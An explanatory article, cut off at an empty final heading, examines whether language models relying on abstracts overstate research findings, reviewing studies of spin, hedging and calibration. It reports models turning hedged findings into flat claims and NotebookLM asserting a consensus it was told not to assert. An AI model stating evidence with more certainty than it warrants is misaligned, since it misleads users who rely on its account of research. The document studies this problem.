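# How confident language models are about research when they have read only the abstract

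## How a model comes to answer from an abstract, and what calibration means

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and students, doctors and researchers now ask them questions they would once have answered by finding and reading a paper. Often the model has only the abstract, the summary of a few hundred words at the start of the paper, and bases its answer on that.

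Calibration is the agreement between how confident a speaker is and how often the speaker is right. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. Thelwall (2026) raised the question of calibration for research findings in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* Thelwall points out that people who read only an abstract know their information is incomplete. People who read a model's answer may get no such warning, and the answer may omit caveats that the researchers included in the body of the paper. Thelwall calls the result a "weak hallucination", an answer that contains no false facts but misrepresents how strong the evidence is.

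### What an abstract contains

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) says in *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal* that an abstract should give the study's background and purpose, its basic procedures, the main findings with effect sizes, and the principal conclusions. It should also "note important limitations, and not overinterpret findings". The committee admits that information in abstracts often differs from what is in the text.

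CONSORT is the standard guideline for reporting randomised trials (experiments that assign patients to treatments by chance). In *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the checklist for the full report ends with an item on the trial's limitations, such as possible bias, imprecision and doubts about how far the result generalises. The separate list for the abstract runs from objectives to funding and has no entry for limitations. Authors can therefore include everything on that list and still leave out every limitation they report in the discussion.

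Most abstracts leave out the study's limitations. In *All That Glitters Isn't Gold*, ter Riet, Chesley and colleagues (2013) examined 300 biomedical papers from 2007 and found that 73% acknowledged at least one limitation in the discussion section, but only 5.3% (16 papers) did so in the abstract. The sample is old, but habits would have had to change a great deal to close that gap.

Newer trial abstracts are lopsided in a similar way. Bralić, Puljak and colleagues (2025), in *Completeness of reporting in abstracts of randomized controlled trials in dental medicine*, checked a random sample of 400 abstracts from leading dental journals against the CONSORT list. All 400 gave a conclusion, but only 7% adequately reported blinding, meaning who knew which treatment each patient was getting, and 5.5% adequately reported harms. None adequately described how the trial had allocated its participants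 to groups. A person or model with only the abstract therefore gets the conclusion but very little of the information needed to judge it.

What abstracts omit varies by field. *How (Not) To Write a Software Engineering Abstract* (2025) reports that 62% of abstracts in software engineering lack a conclusion and 10% lack a result. When the conclusion is missing, the model has to supply the take-home message itself, which can introduce a different kind of error.

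### How a paper reaches a model

Some of what a model can repeat about research comes from its training text, which may include only a paper's abstract or a blog post about it. Older and smaller models, at least, seem to retain little about individual articles. Thelwall (2026), in *Do large language models know basic facts about journal articles?*, gave ChatGPT 4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 64,055 articles from 2021 and asked it questions about them without web search. It rarely named the right journal and had almost no knowledge of the first author's affiliation. The larger ChatGPT 4.1 could identify the journal for only a small majority of the year's most cited papers. The questions covered publication details rather than findings, and newer models may do better, so the study is only weak evidence that a model without search has little to draw on beyond the abstract.

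Abstracts also serve as training targets. Builders of scientific summarisation datasets commonly treat the authors' abstract as the ideal summary of an article, as *Less is More* (2026) points out. A model trained on this data is in effect learning to write abstracts.

Current products also search, and the results depend on what the index covers. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked AI tools to find 102 known articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern behind severe storms in western Europe. A search for the phrase returned 11 results in Web of Science, which covers only titles, abstracts and keywords, and 183 in Google Scholar, which covers full text.

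Many AI research assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. In a common version, the software converts each document in a collection into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. It does the same to the user's question, then gives the model the question along with the text of the documents whose embeddings are closest to it. If the collection contains only abstracts, the model receives no other text from the papers.

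Developers have practical reasons to build the collection from abstracts. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a test of how well search agents find papers that could inspire new research, limits the search to titles and abstracts because embedding methods handle long documents poorly. Full text also costs more to process. *Affinage* (2026) describes a tool that writes accounts of what genes do, normally from the abstracts of published papers. When its developers had it read full manuscripts for a hundred genes, the reading stage used about fifteen times as many tokens, the pieces of text that models process and developers pay for.

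Finally, a user can upload the PDF, which gives the tool the complete paper. Al Kalbani and colleagues did this for all 102 articles in a later part of their study. Uploading only helps someone who already has the file.

### Why the full text is missing

The usual source for how much research is behind paywalls is STM, the trade association of academic publishers. It counts publications in the Scopus database, and its *OA Dashboard* puts the 2025 total at 4.2 million articles, reviews and conference papers. Of these, 44% were free immediately in their final form ("gold" open access), 3% were free as copies in a repository ("green"), and 3% were free to read on the publisher's site without an open licence ("bronze"). The remaining publications, about half the total, were behind a paywall.

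The share was 70% in 2014, but it is now falling slowly if at all. STM's *Total View* gave 54% for 2024, and its previous edition gave 52% for 2023. The 2024 figure is the least certain. In *Methodology & Notes*, STM cautions that embargoes, the delays before authors may post a free copy, are likely to affect the balance between green and subscription-only articles in the latest year.

Half of new papers are behind a paywall, but models can read some of these because developers can pay publishers for a licence and users can lend a tool their own subscription. When Al Kalbani and colleagues signed in to their university library, the coding agent Codex went from finding 42 of the 102 articles to finding 82, and Claude Code went from 15 to 79. They did not test how well the agents answered questions from the articles they found. Nicholson (2025), in *A Smarter Way to License Research Articles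 for AI*, states bluntly that models in general cannot get beyond abstracts and open-access articles, but tools with a login are an exception. Nicholson co-founded the citation service Scite and was arguing for a new kind of licence.

Other obstacles push the number the opposite way, because even free articles can be inaccessible to a model. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website refused Claude Code's automated requests, and Claude Code found none of the society's eleven articles in the set before the login. Wiley serves older articles from the magazine *Weather* as scanned images, which a text search cannot match. The developers of Affinage searched three services that offer free copies for the papers their tool cited and got about 46% of them.

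It is therefore hard to tell from outside how often a given product ends up with only the abstract. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) says only that many deployed systems for answering questions from the literature rely solely on abstracts, because of licensing constraints. Sometimes even the abstract is missing. *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (2025) reports that 45.5% of entries in the May 2024 version of OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works, had no English abstract. Some of those entries are tables of contents and advertisements, but others are ordinary articles from Elsevier and Springer Nature.

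### What "certainty" can mean

The question depends on a distinction between three kinds of certainty, which Thelwall takes from the linguist Ken Hyland. Warranted certainty (Thelwall's "epistemic certainty") is how far the evidence supports a claim, however the claim is worded. Expressed certainty ("linguistic certainty") is how sure a text sounds. Social certainty is how far other researchers accept the claim, which can lag behind the evidence or run ahead of it.

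Authors adjust how certain they sound with hedges, which weaken a claim (*may*, *suggests*), and boosters, which strengthen it (*clearly*, *proves*). Ideally, they match their wording to the strength of the evidence. Ter Riet and colleagues used software to score the hedges in 284 papers, from one point for a mild expression of doubt to five for a strong one. Studies with industry support scored 2.66 points per hundred words, and the others scored 3.54. About half a point of that difference remained after the researchers adjusted for study design, quality, sample size, statistical significance and journal, so something other than these factors was affecting how sure the authors sounded.

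How certain a text sounds depends on more than its hedges. An author who deletes a sentence about the small sample makes the text sound surer without adding any boosters. The body of a paper is also not always a reliable guide to how much certainty is warranted. Ter Riet and colleagues found limitations in 219 papers, and in 183 of those the limitations did not lead to more cautious conclusions.

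Acceptance is easy to confuse with the other two, and models do so. NotebookLM, one of the tools that Al Kalbani and colleagues tested, wrote of "absolute consensus" in the Spanish plume literature, although the prompt had told it not to call anything a consensus unless the papers demonstrated one.

### Accurate, faithful, calibrated

A model's answers can be judged in three distinct ways. Factual accuracy is whether a claim is true. Certainty faithfulness is whether a rewrite or summary keeps the certainty expressed in its source. Calibration is whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right, which only makes sense over many answers. A single wrong answer given with 90% confidence may be one of the one in ten that a well-calibrated model would be expected to get wrong.

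Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, make faithfulness precise. They suppose a function $c(x)$ that gives the expressed certainty of a text as a number from 0 to 1, and compare the original text $x_o$ with the model's version $x_M$:

$$\delta = c(x_M) - c(x_o)$$

If the source reads "evidence suggests that X *may* cause Y" and the rewrite reads "X causes Y", $\delta$ is positive. A change in certainty is called certainty distortion when the rewrite was meant to preserve the meaning. Most of the models tested raised certainty more often than they lowered it. The value of $\delta$ does not depend on whether X actually causes Y.

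Two invented cases illustrate an awkward consequence of that independence. In the first, a hundred abstracts of small drug trials each state flatly that the drug reduces relapses. Readers take this wording to mean about 95% sure, and larger trials later confirm 65 of the hundred findings.

In the first case a model summarises all hundred and copies the flat wording each time. Then $\delta$ is zero and the summaries are perfectly faithful, but they are badly calibrated because the authors' wording conveys 95% confidence in claims that hold up 65% of the time.

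In the second case the model writes that the drug may reduce relapses but that the trial was small, a caution that none of the abstracts contains. Suppose readers take this to mean about 70% sure. Now $\delta$ is −0.25, so the summaries are unfaithful, and by the standard of Belem and colleagues they count as distortion. But the gap between confidence and truth has shrunk from thirty points to five. (Had 95 of the findings held up, the same caution would have made calibration worse. Adding hedges everywhere is not a method.)

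The user's request determines which of the two they should want. Someone who asks for a summary of the abstract wants the first, an account of what the authors claimed, so the flat wording is right. Someone who asks whether the drug works wants the second. A model can sometimes serve both by attributing the claim. "The authors conclude that the drug reduces relapses" is a true report of the abstract even if the drug does nothing, but a reader who wanted to know about the drug may take it as an endorsement.

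### Measuring calibration

The simplest thing to measure is verbalised confidence, a figure that the model itself states with its answer, such as "90% sure". Researchers collect many answers, sort them into groups by stated confidence, and check what fraction of each group is right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\,\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\,\right|$$

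Here $N$ is the total number of answers, $M$ is the number of groups, and $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$. The accuracy $\text{acc}_m$ is the fraction of those $n_m$ answers that are correct, and $\text{conf}_m$ is their average stated confidence.

Say a model gives twenty answers. It puts 90% on ten of them and gets six right, a gap of 0.3. It puts 60% on the other ten and again gets six right, a gap of zero. Each group holds half of the answers, so

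$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{10}{20}\times 0.3 + \tfrac{10}{20}\times 0 = 0.15$$

A perfect score is 0. The formula takes the absolute value of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so the score doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If the model had put 30% on the first ten answers instead of 90%, the result would still be 0.15, though the model would have been underconfident. A model can also score 0 when its confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones, for example by putting 60% on all twenty answers and getting twelve right.

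Applying the measure to research claims raises two further problems. First, most answers about research are in prose, with no percentage attached, and readers disagree about how sure a sentence sounds. When Belem and colleagues had 129 people judge which of two texts conveyed more certainty, agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Second, measuring calibration requires knowing whether a claim is true, and for a recent finding nobody knows yet. Thelwall compares one section of a paper with another, and Belem and colleagues compare a source with its rewrite. Both comparisons are feasible because they don't require that knowledge, but for the same reason neither measures calibration directly.

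### The argument for overconfidence

With these terms in place, the case for expecting overconfident answers looks like this:

1. The model has the abstract of a paper and not its full text.
2. Abstracts tend to express more certainty than the evidence in the paper warrants.
3. When the model turns the abstract into an answer, it keeps that expressed certainty or raises it.
4. The model does not correct for what the abstract leaves out.
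5. Therefore the model's answers tend to express more certainty than the evidence warrants.

Thelwall gives a shorter version of the argument, taking the first premise from what is known about paywalls and copyright, offering measurements that bear on the second, and then inferring a risk of overconfidence. That inference also relies on the third and fourth premises, which Thelwall leaves unstated.

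The third premise can be true even if the model only copies the abstract and exaggerates nothing, as in the first drug-trial case. The fourth is needed because an experienced reader can start from the same inflated abstract and still reach a sensible degree of belief, by remembering that abstracts rarely mention limitations and discounting the claim. If a model did the same, the argument would fail even if the first three premises were true.

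The second premise is the easiest to misread. The conclusion follows only if the abstract claims more than the evidence supports, which is different from claiming more than the paper's discussion section does. A bolder abstract could be about right if the discussion was too timid, and an abstract that matched the discussion exactly would still mislead if the whole paper oversold the finding.

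## Whether abstracts state findings more strongly than the papers behind them

To test the second premise, Thelwall had a language model read thousands of journal articles and rate how strongly the authors stated their main result in different sections. The model was GPT-OSS 120B, which OpenAI lets anyone download and run. The articles came from eight journals published by MDPI, an open-access publisher that provides full articles in a format software can read without errors. Thelwall took a random sample of 5,000 articles from any journal that had more than that.

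In the prompt, Thelwall included the full text of one article and asked whether it had an abstract, a discussion and a conclusion, what its main result was, and how strongly the author claimed that result in each of the three sections, from 1 (very weak) to 10 (very strong). Thelwall asked for the main result before the scores so that all three scores would concern the same claim. The analysis excluded articles without all three scores.

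| Journal | Articles sampled | Articles with all three scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agronomy | 5,000 | 2,432 |
| Electronics | 5,000 | 1,863 |
| Fractal and Fractional | 3,554 | 1,091 |
| Healthcare | 5,000 | 2,955 |
| Humanities | 1,217 | 193 |
| Molecules | 5,000 | 1,472 |
| Social Sciences | 4,302 | 1,840 |
| Sustainability | 5,000 | 2,303 |

That left 14,149 of 34,073 articles, and the losses weren't random. Humanities scholars often write without a separate discussion or conclusion, so the 193 humanities articles that remained are the ones laid out most like science papers.

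In six of the eight journals, the discussion had the lowest average score. The highest was sometimes the conclusion and sometimes the abstract, as in *Healthcare* and *Molecules*. In *Humanities* and *Social Sciences*, the sections scored about the same. Abstracts in *Humanities* scored slightly higher, but that could be chance because there were so few articles.

Most of the differences in the other six journals were statistically significant, but with samples this large even small differences can be. If scores within a journal typically vary by about a point, then with 2,000 articles a difference of only 0.09 between two averages is enough to separate their 95% confidence intervals. The averages also don't show how many abstracts are bolder than their discussions, because a large gap in a few articles can produce the same average as a small gap in all of them.

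### From scored texts to a model's answers

Thelwall infers that models relying on abstracts "may express the results with too much certainty". The scores alone can't establish this, because GPT-OSS only rated the authors' text and never answered questions about the findings. A direct test would be to ask a model about the same finding twice, once with the abstract and once with the whole article, and compare how sure its answers sounded.

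GPT-OSS also had the entire article when it scored the abstract, including any limitations the authors conceded later on, so its ratings aren't those of a model that has read only the abstract. It gave all three scores in one reply, so the score for the abstract could affect the two that followed. The prompt named the sections too, and the model has presumably learned from academic writing that authors hedge in the discussion, so some of the difference may come from the label rather than the wording. Putting each section in its own prompt, without a label, would have avoided these problems.

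Thelwall acknowledges that the study used one model and one publisher, and explains that the aim was to show that such differences are possible, not to find every model that has them. The choice of model can matter a lot for ratings like these. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave a dozen off-the-shelf models the similar task of scoring how far a claim's wording exceeds the evidence for it. The correlation between each model's scores and the reference scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.59.

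Thelwall also did not check the model's ratings against people's. Thelwall considers this unnecessary because the model passes the finding on to the user, so what matters is how models interpret the certainty of scientific writing.

This argument covers how the model rates abstracts, but not how users understand its answers. If GPT-OSS rates an abstract as more certain than people would, that is worth knowing, and human ratings wouldn't change it. But users see the model's words, not its scores. Suppose GPT-OSS gives 8 to "the treatment reduced pain" and 6 to "in this study, the treatment reduced pain", and people hear no difference in certainty between them. Then a model that repeats the bolder version misleads nobody. It is also unclear whether a score the model gives on request has much to do with how it words an answer. Human ratings would have been noisy, since the participants in the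 experiment by Belem and colleagues agreed so poorly, but without any it's hard to tell whether readers would notice the difference.

Thelwall used a second prompt to have GPT-OSS assess hedges, boosters and overall claim strength. The model rated claims as strongest in the formal sciences and weakest in the humanities and social sciences, but Thelwall notes that it may have been using the topic as a cue instead of the wording. This is less of a concern when comparing sections of the same article, because they share a topic.

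### The discussion as a yardstick

The discussion is also a doubtful standard for how much certainty is warranted, because authors use it to raise rival explanations and admit weaknesses, so it contains many hedges even when the result is solid. In Thelwall's data, the conclusion also tended to score above the discussion, so someone who read the whole article would also end with a bolder statement of the findings. Part of the apparent overstatement in abstracts may be common to any short statement of a finding.

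James and colleagues instead judged claims against the evidence in the body of the paper. They took 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences. A panel of eight models, including GPT-OSS 120B, picked out the passages, tables and figures that supported each claim, then scored from 0 to 1 how far the claim went beyond that evidence. When the models rescored the claims with the peer reviewers' comments included, the average score rose by only 0.028.

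In a demonstration, the researchers reworded a claim from one paper while keeping the evidence fixed, then used a model trained on the panel's scores to rate each version for overstatement. The model gave 0.85 to a version beginning "We formally prove", because the paper offered experiments but no proof, and 0.1 to one beginning "Our observations suggest".

Two human evaluators rated 30 of the claims, and agreement between their ratings and the automated scores was 0.62 (1 would be perfect). This is decent support for the panel as a whole, but weaker support for GPT-OSS working alone, as it did in Thelwall's study. James and colleagues wanted to show that models can learn to detect overstatement, and did not aim to count how often it happens. The best evidence on how often overstatement happens comes from human readers, and nearly all of it is from medicine.

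### Abstracts checked against full reports

*A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports* (Li, Abbade and colleagues, 2017) covers 17 studies in which researchers checked biomedical abstracts against the full reports. The level of inconsistency ranged from 4% to 78%, with a median of 39%.

Eleven of the 17 studies compared a conference abstract with a paper that appeared later, sometimes years later, so this figure is not the share of abstracts that mislead. Researchers often submit conference abstracts while a study is still running, and some of the numbers are bound to change. The same limit applies to a newer comparison, *Prepublication abstract-only reports compared with full-text manuscripts for randomised controlled trials* (Sinopoulou, Gordon and colleagues, 2024), which found significant mismatches in 77 pairs of reports on treatments for inflammatory bowel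 disease.

The remaining six studies compared an abstract with the text of the same article, which is the relevant comparison for a model that has only the abstract. Their results are hard to combine because the researchers counted different faults. Harris and colleagues (2002) found that 13% of 400 abstracts in psychology journals contained something inconsistent with the article or absent from it. Ward and colleagues (2004) reported at least one deficiency in 61% of abstracts in pharmacy journals, but they also counted departures from the journals' instructions to authors. Lehmen and colleagues (2014) found faults in 75% of spinal surgery abstracts, partly because they counted abstracts that left out relevant negative results.

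A wrong number in an abstract can make a finding look weaker as easily as stronger, so most of these figures have little bearing on overconfidence. Ochodo and colleagues (2013) provide a more useful figure. They examined 126 papers on the accuracy of diagnostic tests and judged 23% of the abstracts overly optimistic, because they either reported only the best results or stated stronger conclusions or recommendations than the full text did. That is a substantial minority, but well below 39%.

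Abstracts are sometimes more cautious than the papers behind them. Olarte Parra, Bertizzolo and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies*, examined 60 observational studies published in *The BMJ* in 2018. Such studies follow people without assigning them treatments, which makes it difficult to show that one thing causes another. Nineteen of the 60 abstracts described only associations or predictions, but in 11 of those 19 papers the full text suggested that the authors were looking for a cause, for example because they discussed biological plausibility or whether a larger dose had a larger effect. All 29 papers with consistently causal abstracts also used causal language in the full text.

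A causal aim is not the same as a causal claim, and these are 60 papers from one journal. Still, they are a reason not to assume that the error always runs in one direction. (There was some of the familiar kind too. In nine other abstracts the authors set out to examine an association and ended with a causal finding.)

### Spin in trials that missed their main outcome

Research on spin (reporting that makes a treatment look better than the trial's results support) compares abstracts with the trial's results, which are a firmer standard than the wording of the discussion. A trial normally has a primary outcome, the measure on which the researchers planned to judge the treatment. If the difference between the groups on that measure is not statistically significant, the trial has not shown that the treatment works. An abstract that presents the treatment as a success then goes beyond the evidence,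 even if the same claim appears in the discussion.

In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010) examined 72 such trials from December 2006. Two readers found spin in the conclusions of 42 abstracts (58.3%), the source of the common figure of about 60%. The conclusions in 17 of the abstracts dealt only with the treatment's effectiveness.

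More recent counts vary by field. Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025), in *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts*, found spin in 53% of 66 abstracts on allergy and immunology. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* (2023) reports it in 78% of 51 abstracts. The rate was 35% in *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (2026), which covers 71 trials in a type of blood cancer. The most common form of spin in the myeloma trials was optimistic language, such as calling a nonsignificant result "encouraging".

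Definitions of spin also vary. The figure in the title of *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* (2026) depends on counting a failure to mention adverse events as spin, and 90% of the abstracts didn't mention them. Leaving out adverse events is a real fault, but it is different from calling a failed treatment effective.

These percentages apply to trials with disappointing results, not to abstracts in general. Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017), in *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, reviewed 35 reports on spin and found a median spin rate of 60.5% in abstracts of trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes. For a broader group of randomised trials the median was 16.3%, but that figure is based on only two measurements.

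Khan, Lateef and colleagues (2019), in *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, applied Boutron's method to 93 heart-disease trials from six leading journals. The table gives the share of reports with spin in each section, so the abstract can be compared with the rest of the paper.

| Section | Boutron and colleagues, 72 trials | Khan and colleagues, 93 trials |
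|---|---|---|
| Abstract: results | 38% | 41% |
| Abstract: conclusions | 58% | 48% |
| Main text: results | 29% | 38% |
| Main text: discussion | 43% | 38% |
| Main text: conclusions | 50% | 54% |

In both samples, spin was less common in the discussion than in the conclusions of either the abstract or the main text. Thelwall found the same pattern using a different method in different fields, which makes it less likely that GPT-OSS was only responding to the section labels. The samples are small, though, and they differ on whether the conclusions were worse in the abstract or the main text.

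About four in ten of these papers also had spin in the discussion section, so that section is still a poor guide to what the evidence supports.

Spin was about as common in the papers' main texts as in their abstracts. Khan and colleagues found spin in 57% of abstracts and 67% of main texts, though a main text has more sections where it can occur. For trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes, Chiu and colleagues calculated a median spin prevalence of 60.5% in abstracts and 60.3% in main texts.

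Abstracts and main texts may differ more in how severe their spin is than in how often they contain it. Chiu and colleagues report severe spin in the conclusions of 30% of abstracts and 22% of main texts. Severe spin includes conclusions that show no uncertainty or don't mention that the primary outcome failed. But the percentages come from 474 abstracts and 346 main texts, so they don't compare the same set of papers. Khan and colleagues compared the abstract and main text of the same 93 trials. Severe spin was rare in both, and slightly more common in the main texts (eight papers) than in the abstracts (five).

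Abstracts more clearly lack the material a reader could use to recognize spin. Chiu and colleagues cite a study of 43 reports of wound-care trials without a clear primary outcome. Of these reports, 32 included at least one nonsignificant result in the main text, but only 12 did so in the abstract. A model with only the abstract can't find the missing results and discount the spin, as someone with the full paper could. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found that models are more easily swayed by spin than human experts.

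The evidence on spin therefore supports the argument about overconfidence better than Thelwall's scores do. Abstracts of trials that missed their primary outcome often claim more than the evidence supports, as the second premise requires. It's much less clear that these abstracts claim more than the full papers do.

### Fewer hedges since ChatGPT

Researchers now use language models to write and edit their papers, which could change how confident their abstracts sound. Jang, Lee and Choi (2026) looked for this change in *SciZoom*, using 44,946 papers from four machine-learning conferences between 2020 and 2025. They split the papers into those from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and counted ten kinds of hedge, including *may*, *could*, *suggest* and *likely*.

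Hedges were already rare in machine-learning abstracts, and they fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words, a drop of 22.8%. Since the average abstract in both periods had 177 words, hedges went from about one in every three abstracts to one in every four. Assertive words such as *demonstrate*, *outperform* and *prove* hardly changed, going from 9.29 to 9.25 per thousand words.

Jang and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with language models removing hedges. They reason that if the norms of the field had shifted, assertive words should have become more common as hedges became rarer. That doesn't necessarily follow, because authors who want to sound more confident can delete a *may* without adding a *prove*, with or without a language model.

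Hedging may also have been declining already. Thelwall cites a study by Yao and colleagues (2023) of 2,652 articles in the journal *Science*, which found that hedges became less common between 1997 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If hedging declined similarly at machine-learning conferences, the averages for the two periods would differ even if nobody had used a model, so comparing them can't show whether the drop was sudden or gradual.

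The two groups of papers also differ in their mix of conferences. ICLR supplied two thirds of the earlier papers but only about a fifth of the later ones. This difference can't explain the whole result, because hedging also fell within ICLR (by 20.7%) and within NeurIPS (by 31.1%). But the selection of papers within a conference may have changed too. The dataset has 3,783 ICLR papers for 2023 and 2,258 for 2024, which is an odd drop in a fast-growing field, possibly because rejected papers make up a smaller share of the later group. Jang and colleagues leave adjusting for topic and paper length to future work.

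They also did not identify which authors had used a model, but they cite an estimate by Liang and colleagues (2025) that language models had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer-science abstracts by September 2024. If the same share of the later abstracts had been modified and the rest had stayed the same, the modified ones would have had to lose practically every hedge to produce a fall of 22.8%. The true share at these conferences may well be higher, and lighter editing could remove hedges too. Still, the calculation suggests that models would have to remove hedges very thoroughly, or be very widely used, to account for the whole decline.

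*Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021), which used human ratings of scientific findings, also cautions that the number of hedges doesn't necessarily reflect the certainty people perceive. Jang and colleagues tracked abstracts over time but didn't compare them with the body of the same papers, so the decline doesn't show that the gap between the two has widened, since authors may have become less cautious in both.

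## Whether models keep the certainty of the text they rewrite

The third premise is that a model that turns an abstract into an answer keeps the certainty the abstract expresses or raises it. Belem and colleagues have tested this in the most detail, and one of their examples shows how a rewrite can raise certainty.

Researchers studying happiness wrote that, if becoming a parent counts as a good thing in someone's life, the happiness it brings "may be strongest when the event is first experienced". When asked for a one-sentence paraphrase, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote that the happiness "is strongest during the first experience", which states the possibility as a fact. It also replaced the "if" clause with "Considering birth as a positive life event", which takes for granted something the researchers only supposed. A check for invented facts would probably miss both changes, because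 the topic and the comparison are the same.

### How to count the shifts

The difference $\delta$ between the certainty of the rewrite and that of the source is positive in this example. To find out how common such shifts are, Belem and colleagues define certainty distortion (CD) for a whole dataset $\mathcal{D}$ as the share of pairs in which $\delta$ is not zero:

$$\text{CD}(\mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x_o,\,x_M)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}[\delta(x_o,x_M)\neq 0]$$

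The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. Replacing the condition with $\delta>0$ gives the upward part, CD↑, and replacing it with $\delta<0$ gives the downward part, CD↓. If 30 of 100 rewrites sound surer than their sources and 20 sound less sure, CD↑ is 30%, CD↓ is 20% and CD is 50%. Every shift counts equally, whether it is barely perceptible or changes a *may* to an *is*.

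The formula requires a measure of certainty, and existing software measures it poorly. One program that scores each text on its own gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. Belem and colleagues instead had a model judge (a language model that scores the output of other models) compare the two texts directly. The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, received them as Text A and Text B, with no indication of which was the original. It reasoned about each before choosing one of five answers, from "clearly A" through "no clear difference" to "clearly B".

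Model judges can favour a text because of its position, so the judge compared every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If both answers picked the same text, the pair got the weaker of the two labels. For example, if the judge answered "clearly B" when the paraphrase about childbirth came second and "slightly A" when it came first, the pair would get the "slightly" label in favour of the paraphrase. If the answers picked different texts, the pair counted as a tie. The two answers conflicted in this way for 7% to 13% of the paraphrases of scientific findings, depending on the model that wrote them.

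Belem and colleagues then compared the judge's ratings with those of 129 people, who together rated 240 pairs. The people agreed with each other only weakly (about 0.25, as given earlier), even though each had passed a screening test by giving the majority's answer on at least four of five examples. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.47 with the average human rating, while a typical person's correlated at 0.34 with the average of everyone else's. GPT-5.4 mini is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the average reader, but many individual readers would not notice the shifts its ratings show, or would see them going the other way.

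The judge also reports some shifts in certainty that aren't there. In an earlier trial with a slightly different prompt, it compared 100 pairs written to be equally certain and reported a shift in 13 of them, nine upward and four downward. When the certainty did differ, it got the direction right in 99 of 100 pairs where the second text was less certain and 91 of 100 where it was more certain. Errors by the judge could therefore explain most of a distortion rate of about 10%, but not most of a rate of 50%.

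### Single sentences

The main experiment used 397 single-sentence findings from published papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, 400 of them chosen for their hedged wording. Five models paraphrased every sentence, rewrote the findings as a *New York Times* journalist might, and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients. The first four columns of figures show how often the certainty changed, and the last two show the ratio of increases to decreases.

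| Model | Findings: paraphrase | Findings: news | X-ray: paraphrase | X-ray: simplified | Rises per fall, findings | Rises per fall, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
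| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Three of the five models raised the certainty of scientific findings 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered the certainty of findings about equally often. Llama lowered the certainty of X-ray sentences more often than it raised it.

Much of the models' tendency to state findings with more certainty than the source comes from the news task. Averaged over the five models, the news versions expressed more certainty than the source in 39.7% of cases and less in 24.6%. For plain paraphrases, the figures were close to even, at 26.7% and 23.9%. Some models also used stock phrases from science journalism in their news versions. Where a source said that studies "provide evidence that" growth factors can make an amputation wound regenerate, Claude Haiku wrote "Scientists have discovered", while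 GPT-5.4 nano kept the original phrase.

Belem and colleagues also ranked the findings by how certain they originally sounded. In the most hedged quarter, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the sentences. In the most confident quarter, those models lowered it for 20% to 50%. Some movement toward the middle is unavoidable, since sentences at either extreme have little room to become more extreme. But the two quarters are the same size, so these limits alone don't explain why the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Claude Haiku and Gemini also raised the certainty of about 20% of the findings that were already confident.

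Most of the shifts were slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only the pairs that the judge labelled "clearly" different, the distortion rate in the news task fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. Four of the five models still raised certainty 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as they lowered it. An older scoring program trained on human ratings also gave lower rates than the judge, 25% to 36% for paraphrases of findings. By its scores, 21.7% of Llama's paraphrases expressed more certainty than the source and 11.6% expressed less, which places Llama among the models that inflate certainty. Llama's apparent balance may therefore depend on the scoring method.

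The prompt for paraphrasing findings may also have raised the distortion rates. Its instruction to avoid copying phrases from the source discourages models from keeping a *may* or a *suggests* even when they should. The prompt for single X-ray sentences had no such rule, and the models distorted fewer of those sentences, but the two kinds of text differ in many other ways.

Shortening explains at most part of the increase in certainty. Hedges take up words, so a model may drop them when it shortens a sentence, and shorter rewrites were more likely to sound certain. But in the news task, several models raised certainty in roughly half of the rewrites that were within one word of the source's length.

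### Whole abstracts

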